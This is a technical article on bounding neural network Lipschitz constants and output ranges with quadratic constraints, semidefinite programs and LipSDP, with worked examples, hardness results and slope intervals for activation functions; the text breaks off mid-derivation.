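# Quadratic constraints and linear matrix inequalities for bounding neural network Lipschitz constants and outputs

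## Lipschitz constants, output ranges and matrix inequalities

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The constant can be computed exactly only for small networks, so most research focuses on upper bounds. One family of bounds uses tools from control theory. It replaces the exact description of the network's nonlinear parts with quadratic inequalities that those parts satisfy. Whether these inequalities imply a given bound can then be tested by checking the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues, which convex optimization can handle. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues,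 2019) introduced LipSDP, a procedure based on this idea, and closely related work bounds the set of outputs that a network can produce.

### The network and the two quantities

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Write x⁰ = x for the input. Each hidden layer computes

xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ), for k = 0, …, ℓ − 1,

and the output is f(x) = Wˡxˡ + bˡ. The matrices W⁰, …, Wˡ hold the weights and the vectors b⁰, …, bˡ the biases. The function φ applies the same scalar function, the activation function, to every coordinate. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0); the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is another. (Complexity theorists usually count the output layer too, so their "two-layer" network has one hidden layer.)

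The global Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

The norm is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. A local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but with x and y restricted to a given set, so it is never larger than the global one. The output range over a set of inputs is the set of outputs they produce. In practice, people settle for an outer bound, a simple shape that contains the true range.

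One network is small enough to work by hand:

f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0).

The network f has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with W⁰ = (1, 1)ᵀ, b⁰ = (1, −1), W¹ = (1, −1) and no output bias. For x < −1, both neurons are off and f(x) = 0. Between −1 and 1, only the first is on and f(x) = x + 1. For x > 1, both are on, the two copies of x cancel, and f(x) = 2. The largest slope is 1, so the Lipschitz constant L is 1. The local Lipschitz constant over [2, 3] is 0, because f is constant there. The output range is [0, 2] over all inputs and [0.5, 1.5] over inputs in [−0.5, 0.5].

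L can be read off the slopes of any ReLU network, because these networks are piecewise linear. For a network with a single output, L is the length of the longest gradient among the linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) includes a short proof. The straight line from x to y crosses finitely many pieces, and the function's rate of change along the line is at most the length of the longest gradient on every piece.

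When a neural network is the controller in a feedback loop, L bounds the controller's gain, and engineers can use a bound on the gain to prove the loop stable. Output ranges are used in network verification to show that every input in a given set leads to an output in a permitted set, for instance that no sensor reading within the specified limits produces a steering command outside a safe interval. A Lipschitz bound gives a crude output range, since inputs within distance r of x₀ have outputs within L·r of f(x₀). For the small network, with x₀ = 0 and r = 0.5, this gives [0.5, 1.5], which is exact here. With a bound of 2 in place of L = 1, the interval grows to [0, 2].

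### A certificate for classifiers

The best-known use of L is to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. A classifier with several classes computes one score per class and assigns the input to the class with the highest score. Take an input x\* and let m be its margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. In the appendix to the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the predicted class stays the same for every input closer to x\* than

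m / (√2 · L).

The √2 arises because a change in the scores can lower the top score and raise another at the same time. For another class to tie with the top class, the difference between their scores must fall from at least m to zero. The shortest change that closes a gap of m lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, so its length is √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. An input at distance ε from x\* changes the vector of scores by at most L·ε, so no other class can tie with the top class if L·ε is below m/√2.

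Suppose the scores at x\* are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and L = 5. The margin is 2.5. The nearest tie is at scores (2.75, 2.75, 0.5), about 1.77 away, so the certified radius is 1.77/5, or about 0.35. A looser bound of L ≤ 10 halves the certified radius to about 0.18, which is still valid. But if L were underestimated as 2.5, the computed radius would be 0.71, and there might well be a misclassified input inside it.

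The same argument works with a local constant, provided that the certified ball lies inside the set over which the constant holds. The ball can be smaller than necessary even when L is exact, because the factor √2 assumes that a change in the input can move the two leading scores in opposite directions at the maximum rate L allows, which is not possible in many networks. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores directly avoids this problem, but requires a separate bound for each pair of classes.

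### Why upper bounds

Lower bounds on L are easy to find, since the ratio of the distance between any two outputs to the distance between their inputs is one. But a certificate must guarantee that no other pair of inputs gives a larger ratio. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, gave this as the reason to prefer upper bounds when exact computation is infeasible.

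They also showed that, given a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a number, deciding whether L is at most that number is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm that works on every such network would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, which few computer scientists expect. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, minimizing a concave quadratic function over a hypercube. The hypercube might come from the hidden neurons, since each is either on or off. A layer of n neurons allows up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own gradient.

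Jordan and Dimakis (2020) argued in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is intractable in general when distances between inputs are measured in the 1-norm or the maximum norm. They showed how to turn any graph into a ReLU network whose Lipschitz constant equals the size of the graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. The network has one input per vertex and first clamps each input to the interval from −1 to 1 using the function max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) − 1, which is the small network above shifted down by 1. A second layer has one neuron per vertex, which switches on only when that vertex's value is close to 1 and the values of all its neighbours are close to −1. Two adjacent vertices can therefore never both have their neurons on. Each neuron that is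 on adds at most 1 to the size of the gradient, so the maximum size of the gradient is the size of the largest independent set. Because that number is hard to approximate, Jordan and Dimakis concluded that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network.

They stated this result under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. It was a standard assumption until October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-found refutation with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, so the result of Scaman and Virmaux stands. The inapproximability result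 also stands, because Froese and colleagues restate it as NP-hardness and give a stronger version. With two hidden layers, approximating L within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, including for the Euclidean norm. The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever produces a positive output. Adding a ReLU on top of such a network gives a new network that is constantly zero, with L = 0, exactly when the original has no positive output. An algorithm that approximates L within a guaranteed factor must distinguish zero from nonzero, so it would also decide whether the original network has a positive output.

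It follows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time upper bound on L can stay within a fixed factor, such as ten, of the true value for all networks with two hidden layers. This includes bounds from semidefinite programs. The networks where a bound fails this badly may be rare in practice, but we can't tell how rare from a worst-case theorem.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant can be hard even for networks with special structure. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative weights after the first layer, which makes the function convex. It proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d for every p-norm with rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean norm. This is strong evidence against any algorithm whose running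 time is polynomial in the size of the network with d affecting only a separate factor. For the 1-norm, polynomial time suffices. The paper also argues that brute-force enumeration, which takes roughly n^(d−1) time for n neurons, is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis still stood when the paper appeared in August 2026 but was refuted in October, so this implication remains correct but no longer shows that brute force is the best possible. The proof of W[1]-hardness does not use the hypothesis.

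Output ranges are also hard to compute. Approximating the largest output of a ReLU network over a set defined by linear inequalities is NP-hard within any multiplicative factor, even with one hidden layer. Exact methods exist for both Lipschitz constants and output ranges, but their running times can grow exponentially.

### The norm product

The cheapest upper bound treats the layers one at a time. If one function stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. For a layer x ↦ Wx + b the exact factor is the spectral norm of W,

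‖W‖ = the largest value of ‖Wv‖ over vectors v of length 1,

which is also the largest singular value of W, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. A few rounds of multiplying a vector by WᵀW and rescaling it usually give a good estimate. ReLU and tanh stretch nothing by more than 1. Multiplying everything together gives the norm product:

L ≤ ‖Wˡ‖ · ‖Wˡ⁻¹‖ ⋯ ‖W⁰‖.

The bound is valid for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1. Scaman and Virmaux trace it to the 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that drew attention to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that make a classifier fail. For some activations, the bound can be tightened without extra computation. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as having Lipschitz constant 1, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct this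 to 1/4. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but each sigmoid layer makes it too large by a factor of 4.

For the small network, W⁰ = (1, 1)ᵀ turns an input change of 1 into the vector (1, 1), of length √2, so ‖W⁰‖ = √2. The row W¹ = (1, −1) also has norm √2. The norm product is √2 · √2 = 2, twice the true constant, because it ignores the directions of the changes. W¹ scales a change by √2 only if the change is in the direction (1, −1), but W⁰ produces changes only in the direction (1, 1), which W¹ sends to zero. The ReLUs can alter the direction by switching one neuron off, which leaves (1, 0), and W¹ turns that into 1.

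The norm of the product of the weight matrices, ‖Wˡ⋯W⁰‖, is not a safe alternative. Fazlyab and colleagues use it as a lower bound on L, but for ReLU networks it can exceed L. For example, the network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) equals x, so L = 1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2.

### Matrix inequalities and the Schur complement

Tracking directions as well as lengths requires inequalities between quadratic functions of vectors, which are naturally written with symmetric matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, when vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, M has no negative eigenvalue. M ⪯ 0 means that −M is positive semidefinite.

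A linear matrix inequality (LMI) is a condition of this kind on a matrix that depends linearly on some unknown numbers z₁, …, zₘ, apart from a constant term:

F₀ + z₁F₁ + … + zₘFₘ ⪰ 0,

with fixed symmetric matrices F₀, …, Fₘ. A semidefinite program (SDP) is the problem of minimizing a linear function of the unknowns subject to one or more LMIs. The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite, so the permitted values of the unknowns form a convex set and every local minimum is a global one. Under mild conditions, standard solvers approximate the minimum to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, although "polynomial" can still mean slow for a large matrix.

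The spectral norm makes a good first example. For any vector v,

vᵀ(ρI − WᵀW)v = ρ‖v‖² − ‖Wv‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. So ρI − WᵀW ⪰ 0 holds exactly when W stretches no vector by more than √ρ, and the smallest such ρ is ‖W‖². For W⁰ = (1, 1)ᵀ the condition is simply ρ − 2 ≥ 0, which gives √2 again. The unknown is the square of the bound, because ρ enters the matrix linearly and its square root would not.

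The Schur complement is a rule for trading a large matrix inequality against a smaller one. In the 2-by-2 case, take the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), where c > 0. Completing the square gives

au² + 2buv + cv² = c(v + bu/c)² + (a − b²/c)u².

One can always choose v to make the first term on the right zero, so the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when a − b²/c, the Schur complement of c, is nonnegative. For the matrix with rows (ρ, 3) and (3, 2), the condition is ρ ≥ 9/2. It fails at ρ = 4, where the quadratic form at the vector (1, −1.5) is 4 − 9 + 4.5 = −0.5.

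The rule carries over to blocks. If C is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), the matrix with block rows (A, B) and (Bᵀ, C) is positive semidefinite exactly when A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ ⪰ 0. Replacing the second condition with the first removes products of unknowns. When W is unknown, as it is during training, ρI − WᵀW ⪰ 0 is not an LMI, because WᵀW is quadratic in the entries of W. The matrix with block rows (ρI, Wᵀ) and (W, I) is linear in both ρ and W, and it is positive semidefinite exactly when ρI − WᵀW ⪰ 0. For W⁰ this is the 3-by-3 matrix with rows (ρ, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the condition is again ρ ≥ 2.

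## Describing activation functions by quadratic constraints

Two kinds of quadratic inequality can describe a network's activation functions. A quadratic constraint (QC) holds for every input-output pair of the function. An incremental quadratic constraint holds for the differences between any two such pairs. Lipschitz bounds need the incremental kind because they compare two inputs, while bounds on output ranges can use constraints on single pairs.

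### From slopes to a matrix

Let φ be an activation function acting on a single number z. It is slope-restricted on [α, β] if every chord of its graph has a slope between α and β:

α ≤ (φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′) ≤ β, for all z ≠ z′.

In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues turn this pair of inequalities into a single quadratic one. Write Δz = z − z′ and Δy = φ(z) − φ(z′), so that the slope is s = Δy/Δz. The number s lies between α and β exactly when

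(s − α)(s − β) ≤ 0.

Multiplying by (Δz)², which is positive, clears the fraction:

(Δy − αΔz)(Δy − βΔz) ≤ 0.

Expanding the product and multiplying by −2 gives

−2αβ(Δz)² + 2(α + β)ΔzΔy − 2(Δy)² ≥ 0.

The left-hand side is the quadratic form of the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (−2αβ, α + β) and (α + β, −2), evaluated at the vector (Δz, Δy). Every step is reversible, so the quadratic inequality is equivalent to the slope condition.

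For the interval [0, 1], the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, −2), and the constraint is 2Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0. For a ReLU evaluated at z = 2 and z′ = −1, Δz = 3 and Δy = 2, so the left-hand side is 4. If both points lie on the same side of the kink, the slope is 0 or 1, so the left-hand side is 0.

A network with n hidden neurons has n of these constraints. Multiply the i-th by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, add them all up, and place the weights on the diagonal of a matrix T, the multiplier. With Δz and Δy now standing for vectors with one entry per neuron, the sum reads

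−2αβ ΔzᵀTΔz + 2(α + β) ΔzᵀTΔy − 2 ΔyᵀTΔy ≥ 0,

which is the quadratic form of the matrix with block rows (−2αβT, (α + β)T) and ((α + β)T, −2T). Adding the constraints loses nothing as long as T stays free, because setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 recovers any single constraint. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use this diagonal form. The LipSDP paper had also allowed terms in T that couple pairs of neurons, which is the part that proved false.

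In the network f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0), the biases cancel in the differences, so both neurons have Δz = Δx. Moving from x = −2 to x = 2 raises the first neuron's output from 0 to 3 and the second's from 0 to 1. The stacked constraint evaluates to 2λ₁ · 3 · (4 − 3) + 2λ₂ · 1 · (4 − 1) = 6λ₁ + 6λ₂, which is nonnegative for all permitted weights λ₁ and λ₂.

### Sectors, slopes and exact descriptions

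A weaker condition than slope restriction looks at one point at a time. A function is sector-bounded in [α, β] if

(φ(z) − αz)(φ(z) − βz) ≤ 0 for all z,

meaning that its graph lies between the lines y = αz and y = βz. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, the paper behind the DeepSDP method for output ranges, set out how the two conditions relate. A slope-restricted function that passes through the origin is also sector-bounded in the same interval. More generally, slope restriction amounts to a sector condition centred on every point of the graph instead of only on the origin.

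A sector-bounded function need not be slope-restricted. The "hard shrink" function, which returns 0 when |z| ≤ 0.5 and z otherwise, is sector-bounded in [0, 1] because its graph stays between the lines y = 0 and y = z. But its output jumps from 0 at z = 0.5 to 0.51 at z = 0.51. The chord between these points has slope 51, and this slope grows without bound as the chord shortens toward the jump. A sector condition alone therefore cannot give a Lipschitz bound. The sigmoid function is slope-restricted, but it lies in no sector through the origin because its value at 0 is 1/2.

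ReLU allows an exact description. A pair (z, y) lies on its graph if and only if

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0.

The equation forces y to be either 0 or z, and the two inequalities make it the larger of these. The DeepSDP paper and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) both use these conditions. The inequalities are linear, so DeepSDP appends a constant 1 to the vector (z, y), which lets a quadratic form contain linear terms. The equation gives some extra freedom because its weight in a sum of constraints may have either sign.

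The sector condition for [0, 1] allows the pair (z, y) = (2, 1), which is not on the graph of ReLU. The slope condition for [0, 1] holds for ReLU, but also for tanh, the identity, the zero function and y = z/2.

### Why the description is an outer one

When quadratic constraints replace the activation functions, the analysis covers everything that satisfies the constraints, including the original network. Any bound that holds for this whole set therefore holds for the network. However, the analysis cannot prove a property that is true of the network but fails for some other member of the set.

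In the small network, for example, the output never decreases as x grows. But the slope constraints allow Δy₁ = 0 and Δy₂ = Δx, which would lower the output by Δx when x increases. This never happens in the real network, because the second neuron is on only when the first is on too. The slope constraints alone are therefore not enough to prove that f is nondecreasing. They are still enough to prove the Lipschitz bound L ≤ 1, because they keep both Δy₁ and Δy₂ between 0 and Δx, so the two differ by at most |Δx|.

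The slack comes from losing the relation between neurons. Taking differences removes the biases, and with them the information about which neuron switches on first. The constraint on an individual ReLU adds no slack, because the differences of one ReLU fill the entire region that the [0, 1] constraint permits. For any Δz > 0 and any s between 0 and 1, moving the input from −(1 − s)Δz to sΔz raises the output by exactly sΔz.

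### Slope intervals of common activations

The slope of a chord is the average of the derivative between its endpoints, so the tightest slope interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of the derivative, or to the limits it approaches. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) lists intervals for most of the activation functions in PyTorch. Decimals in the table below are rounded outwards.

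| Activation | Definition | Tightest slope interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | [0, 1] |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 < a < 1 | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise az | [a, 1] |
| tanh | tanh(z) | [0, 1] |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | [0, 1/4] |
| ELU, a > 0 | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise a(eᶻ − 1) | [0, max(1, a)] |
| SiLU | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | [−0.100, 1.100] |
| GELU | z times the standard normal distribution function at z | [−0.129, 1.129] |

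Published slope intervals are not always tight. The LipSDP and DeepSDP papers both give [0, 1] for the sigmoid, and so do Juston and colleagues six years later, although Pauli and colleagues had given [0, 1/4] in 2020. As with the norm product, a wider interval only loosens the bound, but an interval that is too narrow can make it invalid. The DeepSDP paper gives [0, 1] for the exponential linear unit (ELU) with any a > 0, but for a = 2 the slope just below zero is close to 2, so a "bound" computed from [0, 1] could be smaller than the true constant.

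GELU and SiLU are not monotone, so α is negative. The LipSDP paper requires α ≥ 0 in its definition of slope restriction and asserts that all activation functions in deep learning meet the requirement. GELU, a common choice in transformer language models, does not: its graph dips below zero for negative inputs, and its slope reaches about −0.129 at z = −√2. This does little harm to the theory, because the derivation above never used the sign of α. With the GELU interval, the constraint becomes

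0.291(Δz)² + 2ΔzΔy − 2(Δy)² ≥ 0.

The first coefficient is zero for ReLU but positive for GELU, so the GELU constraint allows small output changes in the direction opposite to the input change. In the matrix inequality for a Lipschitz bound, this positive coefficient counteracts the −ρ term, where ρ is the squared bound, and tends to make the bound larger. Software that fixes α at 0 uses a constraint that is valid but loose for leaky ReLU and invalid for GELU. The norm product must also be multiplied by 1.129 for each layer of GELUs.

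A slope interval also describes a smooth curve only roughly. If the inputs to a neuron are known to lie in a limited range, a narrower interval may apply. The DeepSDP paper also suggests enclosing tanh in the intersection of several sectors centred on different points. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) automates the search for such constraints. The method samples points on and off the curve, then fits a quadratic function that is positive at the points on the curve and negative at the others. Because the fit checks only the sampled points, a second step looks for an algebraic proof, built from sums of squares of polynomials, that the function is nonnegative on the whole curve. Since tanh is not a polynomial, this step uses polynomial approximations with a known error.

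For tanh on [−20, 20], the procedure produced eight constraints. These and y² ≤ 1 were used to bound the outputs of randomly generated tanh networks in 27 configurations, with 100 networks in each. Using only the generic pair y(z − y) ≥ 0 and y² ≤ 1 made the output intervals between 38.7% and 94.8% wider on average, depending on the configuration. However, the tighter description increased the average computation time from about 15 seconds to about 300 for networks with 10 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 neurons. The eight constraints apply to single input-output pairs, so the improvement in output bounds does not carry over directly to Lipschitz constants.

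### Origins in control theory

Control engineers used such descriptions decades before anyone applied them to neural networks. In the 1940s the Soviet scientist Anatoly Lur'e studied feedback loops that join a linear system to one nonlinear component, such as a saturating actuator. The Lur'e problem is to determine whether the loop is stable for every component whose graph lies in a given sector. If it is, an engineer needs to know only that the component lies in that sector to guarantee stability.

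In 1968 George Zames and Peter Falb studied components with restricted slope. This class is smaller than the sector-bounded one, so its members satisfy more inequalities. The weights that generate these extra inequalities are now called Zames–Falb multipliers. In *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997), Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer unified many such results in a framework that describes each difficult component of a system by quadratic inequalities that hold after integration over time. A matrix inequality then establishes stability. An activation function has no memory, so its constraints hold at every instant and the integral is unnecessary.

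A neural network has the same form once we group all its activation functions into one nonlinear block and all its weights into one linear block. The DeepSDP paper draws the analogy explicitly, treating the layer number as time and the network as a system that applies the same nonlinearity at every step.

### All the quadratic constraints that ReLU satisfies

Slope, sector and sign conditions each yield some quadratic constraints for ReLU. For n ReLU neurons with input vector z and output vector y = max(z, 0), *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives all the constraints that use a quadratic form in (z, y) without an appended constant. These correspond to the symmetric matrices M whose quadratic form is nonnegative at every such pair (z, y).

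Once the sign of every input is fixed, each neuron is either on, with yᵢ = zᵢ, or off, with yᵢ = 0, so the pair (z, y) depends linearly on the absolute values |z₁|, …, |zₙ|. Substituting this into the quadratic form of M gives a smaller quadratic form in the absolute values. For M to be a valid constraint, this smaller form must be nonnegative whenever all its arguments are. A matrix with this property is called copositive. Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has the quadratic form 2a₁a₂, which is nonnegative for nonnegative a₁ and a₂ but negative at (1, −1). There are 2ⁿ sign patterns, and M is a valid constraint exactly when all 2ⁿ of the smaller matrices are copositive.

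For a single neuron, let M have rows (p, q) and (q, r). The conditions are p ≥ 0 when the neuron is off and p + 2q + r ≥ 0 when it is on, since then z = y. The slope matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, −2) makes both expressions 0, so its negative is also valid, and the two constraints together give y(y − z) = 0.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that the only other function satisfying every constraint in the complete set is the flipped ReLU, min(z, 0) = −max(−z, 0), applied to every neuron. Their proof considers functions whose i-th output depends only on the i-th input, and it needs at least two neurons. (With one neuron, the identity and the zero function also satisfy the constraints.) The equation yᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) = 0 forces each output to be 0 or zᵢ. The constraint yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 for two different neurons rules out outputs of opposite sign, so either all outputs are nonnegative everywhere or all are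 nonpositive everywhere. In the nonnegative case, set zⱼ = −1. Then yⱼ = 0, and the constraint (yᵢ − zᵢ)(yⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0 reduces to yᵢ ≥ zᵢ, which leaves only ReLU. The nonpositive case leads to the flipped ReLU in the same way.

Quadratic forms cannot distinguish ReLU from the flipped ReLU, min(z, 0), because their values do not change when every entry of a vector changes sign. Negating both entries of a point (z, y) on the graph of ReLU gives a point on the graph of the flipped ReLU, and vice versa. For example, (2, 2) becomes (−2, −2), and (−3, 0) becomes (3, 0). Any constraint on a quadratic form that holds on one graph therefore holds on the other.

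Flipping both neurons of the small network, which replaces max(z, 0) with min(z, 0), changes its output from f(x) to 2 − f(x), because max(z, 0) + min(z, 0) = z and (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2. Even the complete set of quadratic constraints is therefore not enough to show that f(2) is 2 rather than 0, although the Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases. Appending a constant removes the ambiguity about outputs because it allows the constraint y ≥ 0, which the flipped ReLU violates.

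The complete set is mostly of theoretical use, because testing whether a single matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, and 20 neurons give more than a million matrices. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore replace copositivity with a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can handle: the matrix must be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. The two conditions coincide for matrices up to size 4-by-4. In a test on a feedback loop with four ReLUs, they scaled up the influence of the ReLUs until the stability proof failed. With a simpler subset of the constraints, the proof failed at a scale of 0.699, while with the complete set it worked up to about 1.10. Khalife and colleagues consider the complete set too computationally demanding to impose across all the hidden neurons of a network, and apply a simpler family of ReLU constraints to small blocks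 of neurons instead. There is also a complete incremental set, with 4ⁿ conditions.

### Activations that sort or reflect

Some activation functions act on groups of neurons, and slope restriction does not apply to them. MaxMin, for example, takes two inputs and returns the larger followed by the smaller. When its input changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2), its output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The first output changes although the first input does not, so no finite slope interval can relate the two. GroupSort generalizes MaxMin by sorting groups of any fixed size. The Householder activation, which also includes MaxMin as a special case, leaves vectors on one side of a hyperplane through the origin unchanged and reflects those on the other side across it. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants favour these functions because, unlike ReLU, they preserve the length of gradients that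 pass through them.

MaxMin can be rewritten with ReLUs:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − max(x₂ − x₁, 0).

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that applying LipSDP to this version gives ρ = 2, a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant is 1. The bound is loose because the slope constraints treat the two ReLUs as independent, when in fact one switches on exactly when the other switches off. If both could be off at once, the output would be (x₂, x₂), and an input change of (0, 1) would produce an output change of (1, 1), which is √2 times as long.

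Pauli and colleagues' alternative uses two facts about sorting. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, so ‖Δy‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² within each group. It also preserves sums, so the entries of Δy and Δx have the same total. The inequality takes a nonnegative weight. The equality of the totals gives several quadratic equations, since the square of one total equals both the square of the other and their product, and the weights on these equations may have either sign. For the Householder activation, the component of the vector parallel to the hyperplane replaces the sum, because a reflection leaves it unchanged. In their large computations, Pauli and colleagues dropped the terms that contain the product of the two totals, and they found no loss of accuracy in their tests.

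They tested the new constraints on MaxMin networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. The table gives some of the resulting Euclidean bounds, with a lower bound from 200,000 sampled gradients for comparison.

| Network | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | Rewritten with ReLUs | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 units each | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
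| 8 layers, 64 units each | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 32 units each | 267 | 17,432 | not reported | 73,405 |

Rewriting with ReLUs gives a worse bound than the norm product in all three networks where both are available, so the choice of constraints matters at least as much as the use of semidefinite programming. The new constraints were also faster on the eight-layer network, taking 116 seconds instead of 1,426. However, the ReLU version was about 2% tighter on two of the two-layer networks when input changes were measured in the maximum norm. At 18 layers, the new bound is less than a quarter of the norm product but still 65 times the largest gradient found by sampling. Since sampling can miss the steepest point, the true constant could lie anywhere between that gradient and the new bound.

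## From activation constraints to a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound is itself an incremental quadratic constraint. Take two inputs x and x′, and write Δx for x − x′ and Δf for f(x) − f(x′). Squaring both sides of ‖Δf‖ ≤ √ρ‖Δx‖ gives

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 0,

which is the quadratic form of the matrix with block rows (ρI, 0) and (0, −I), evaluated at (Δx, Δf). Squaring loses nothing, because both sides are nonnegative. The task is therefore to derive one quadratic inequality about the whole network from n quadratic inequalities about its hidden neurons. The S-procedure is the standard way to do this: add up nonnegative multiples of the known inequalities, and check that the total never exceeds the left-hand side of the wanted one. LipSDP searches for the multiples that allow the smallest ρ.

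### The theorem for one hidden layer

Let f(x) = W¹φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹, where every neuron's activation function is slope-restricted on [α, β]. Let T be a diagonal matrix with nonnegative entries, one per neuron, and let M(ρ, T) be the matrix with block rows

(−2αβW⁰ᵀTW⁰ − ρI, (α + β)W⁰ᵀT) and ((α + β)TW⁰, −2T + W¹ᵀW¹).

If M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 for some such T, then √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. Fazlyab and colleagues stated this theorem in 2019 for a larger class of matrices T, but Pauli and colleagues showed that it holds in general only for diagonal T. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) restates it with T diagonal.

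The proof follows a change in the input through the network. Let Δz be the change in the inputs to the hidden neurons and Δy the change in their outputs. The biases cancel, so Δz = W⁰Δx. Substituting this into the weighted sum of the slope constraints gives

S = −2αβ ΔxᵀW⁰ᵀTW⁰Δx + 2(α + β) ΔxᵀW⁰ᵀTΔy − 2 ΔyᵀTΔy ≥ 0.

The output bias cancels too, so Δf = W¹Δy and ‖Δf‖² = ΔyᵀW¹ᵀW¹Δy. Now multiply M(ρ, T) by the stacked vector (Δx, Δy) on the right and by its transpose on the left. The terms containing T add up to S, and the other two are ‖Δf‖² and −ρ‖Δx‖²:

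(Δx, Δy)ᵀ M(ρ, T) (Δx, Δy) = S + ‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖².

Since M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0, the left-hand side is at most zero. Therefore ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖² − S ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², where the second inequality holds because S ≥ 0. The inputs x and x′ were arbitrary, so the bound is global.

The proof requires only that the slope interval is correct for every neuron, the entries of T are nonnegative, and M(ρ, T) has no positive eigenvalue. It does not use the original requirement that α ≥ 0, and f need not be differentiable.

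M(ρ, T) is linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ subject to M(ρ, T) ⪯ 0 is a semidefinite program. A solver is used to find a good T. Checking the result requires only an eigenvalue computation, with some allowance for rounding, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the solver.

### The small network worked by hand

For f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0), the slope interval is [0, 1], W⁰ = (1, 1)ᵀ and W¹ = (1, −1). Try T = tI, which gives both neurons the same weight t. Then −M(ρ, T) has the rows

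(ρ, −t, −t), (−t, 2t − 1, 1) and (−t, 1, 2t − 1),

and it must be positive semidefinite. The lower right 2-by-2 block has eigenvalue 2t in the direction (1, 1) and 2t − 2 in the direction (1, −1), so t must be at least 1. The vector (−t, −t) beside it points along (1, 1), where inverting the block means dividing by 2t. The Schur complement is therefore

ρ − 2t²/(2t) = ρ − t,

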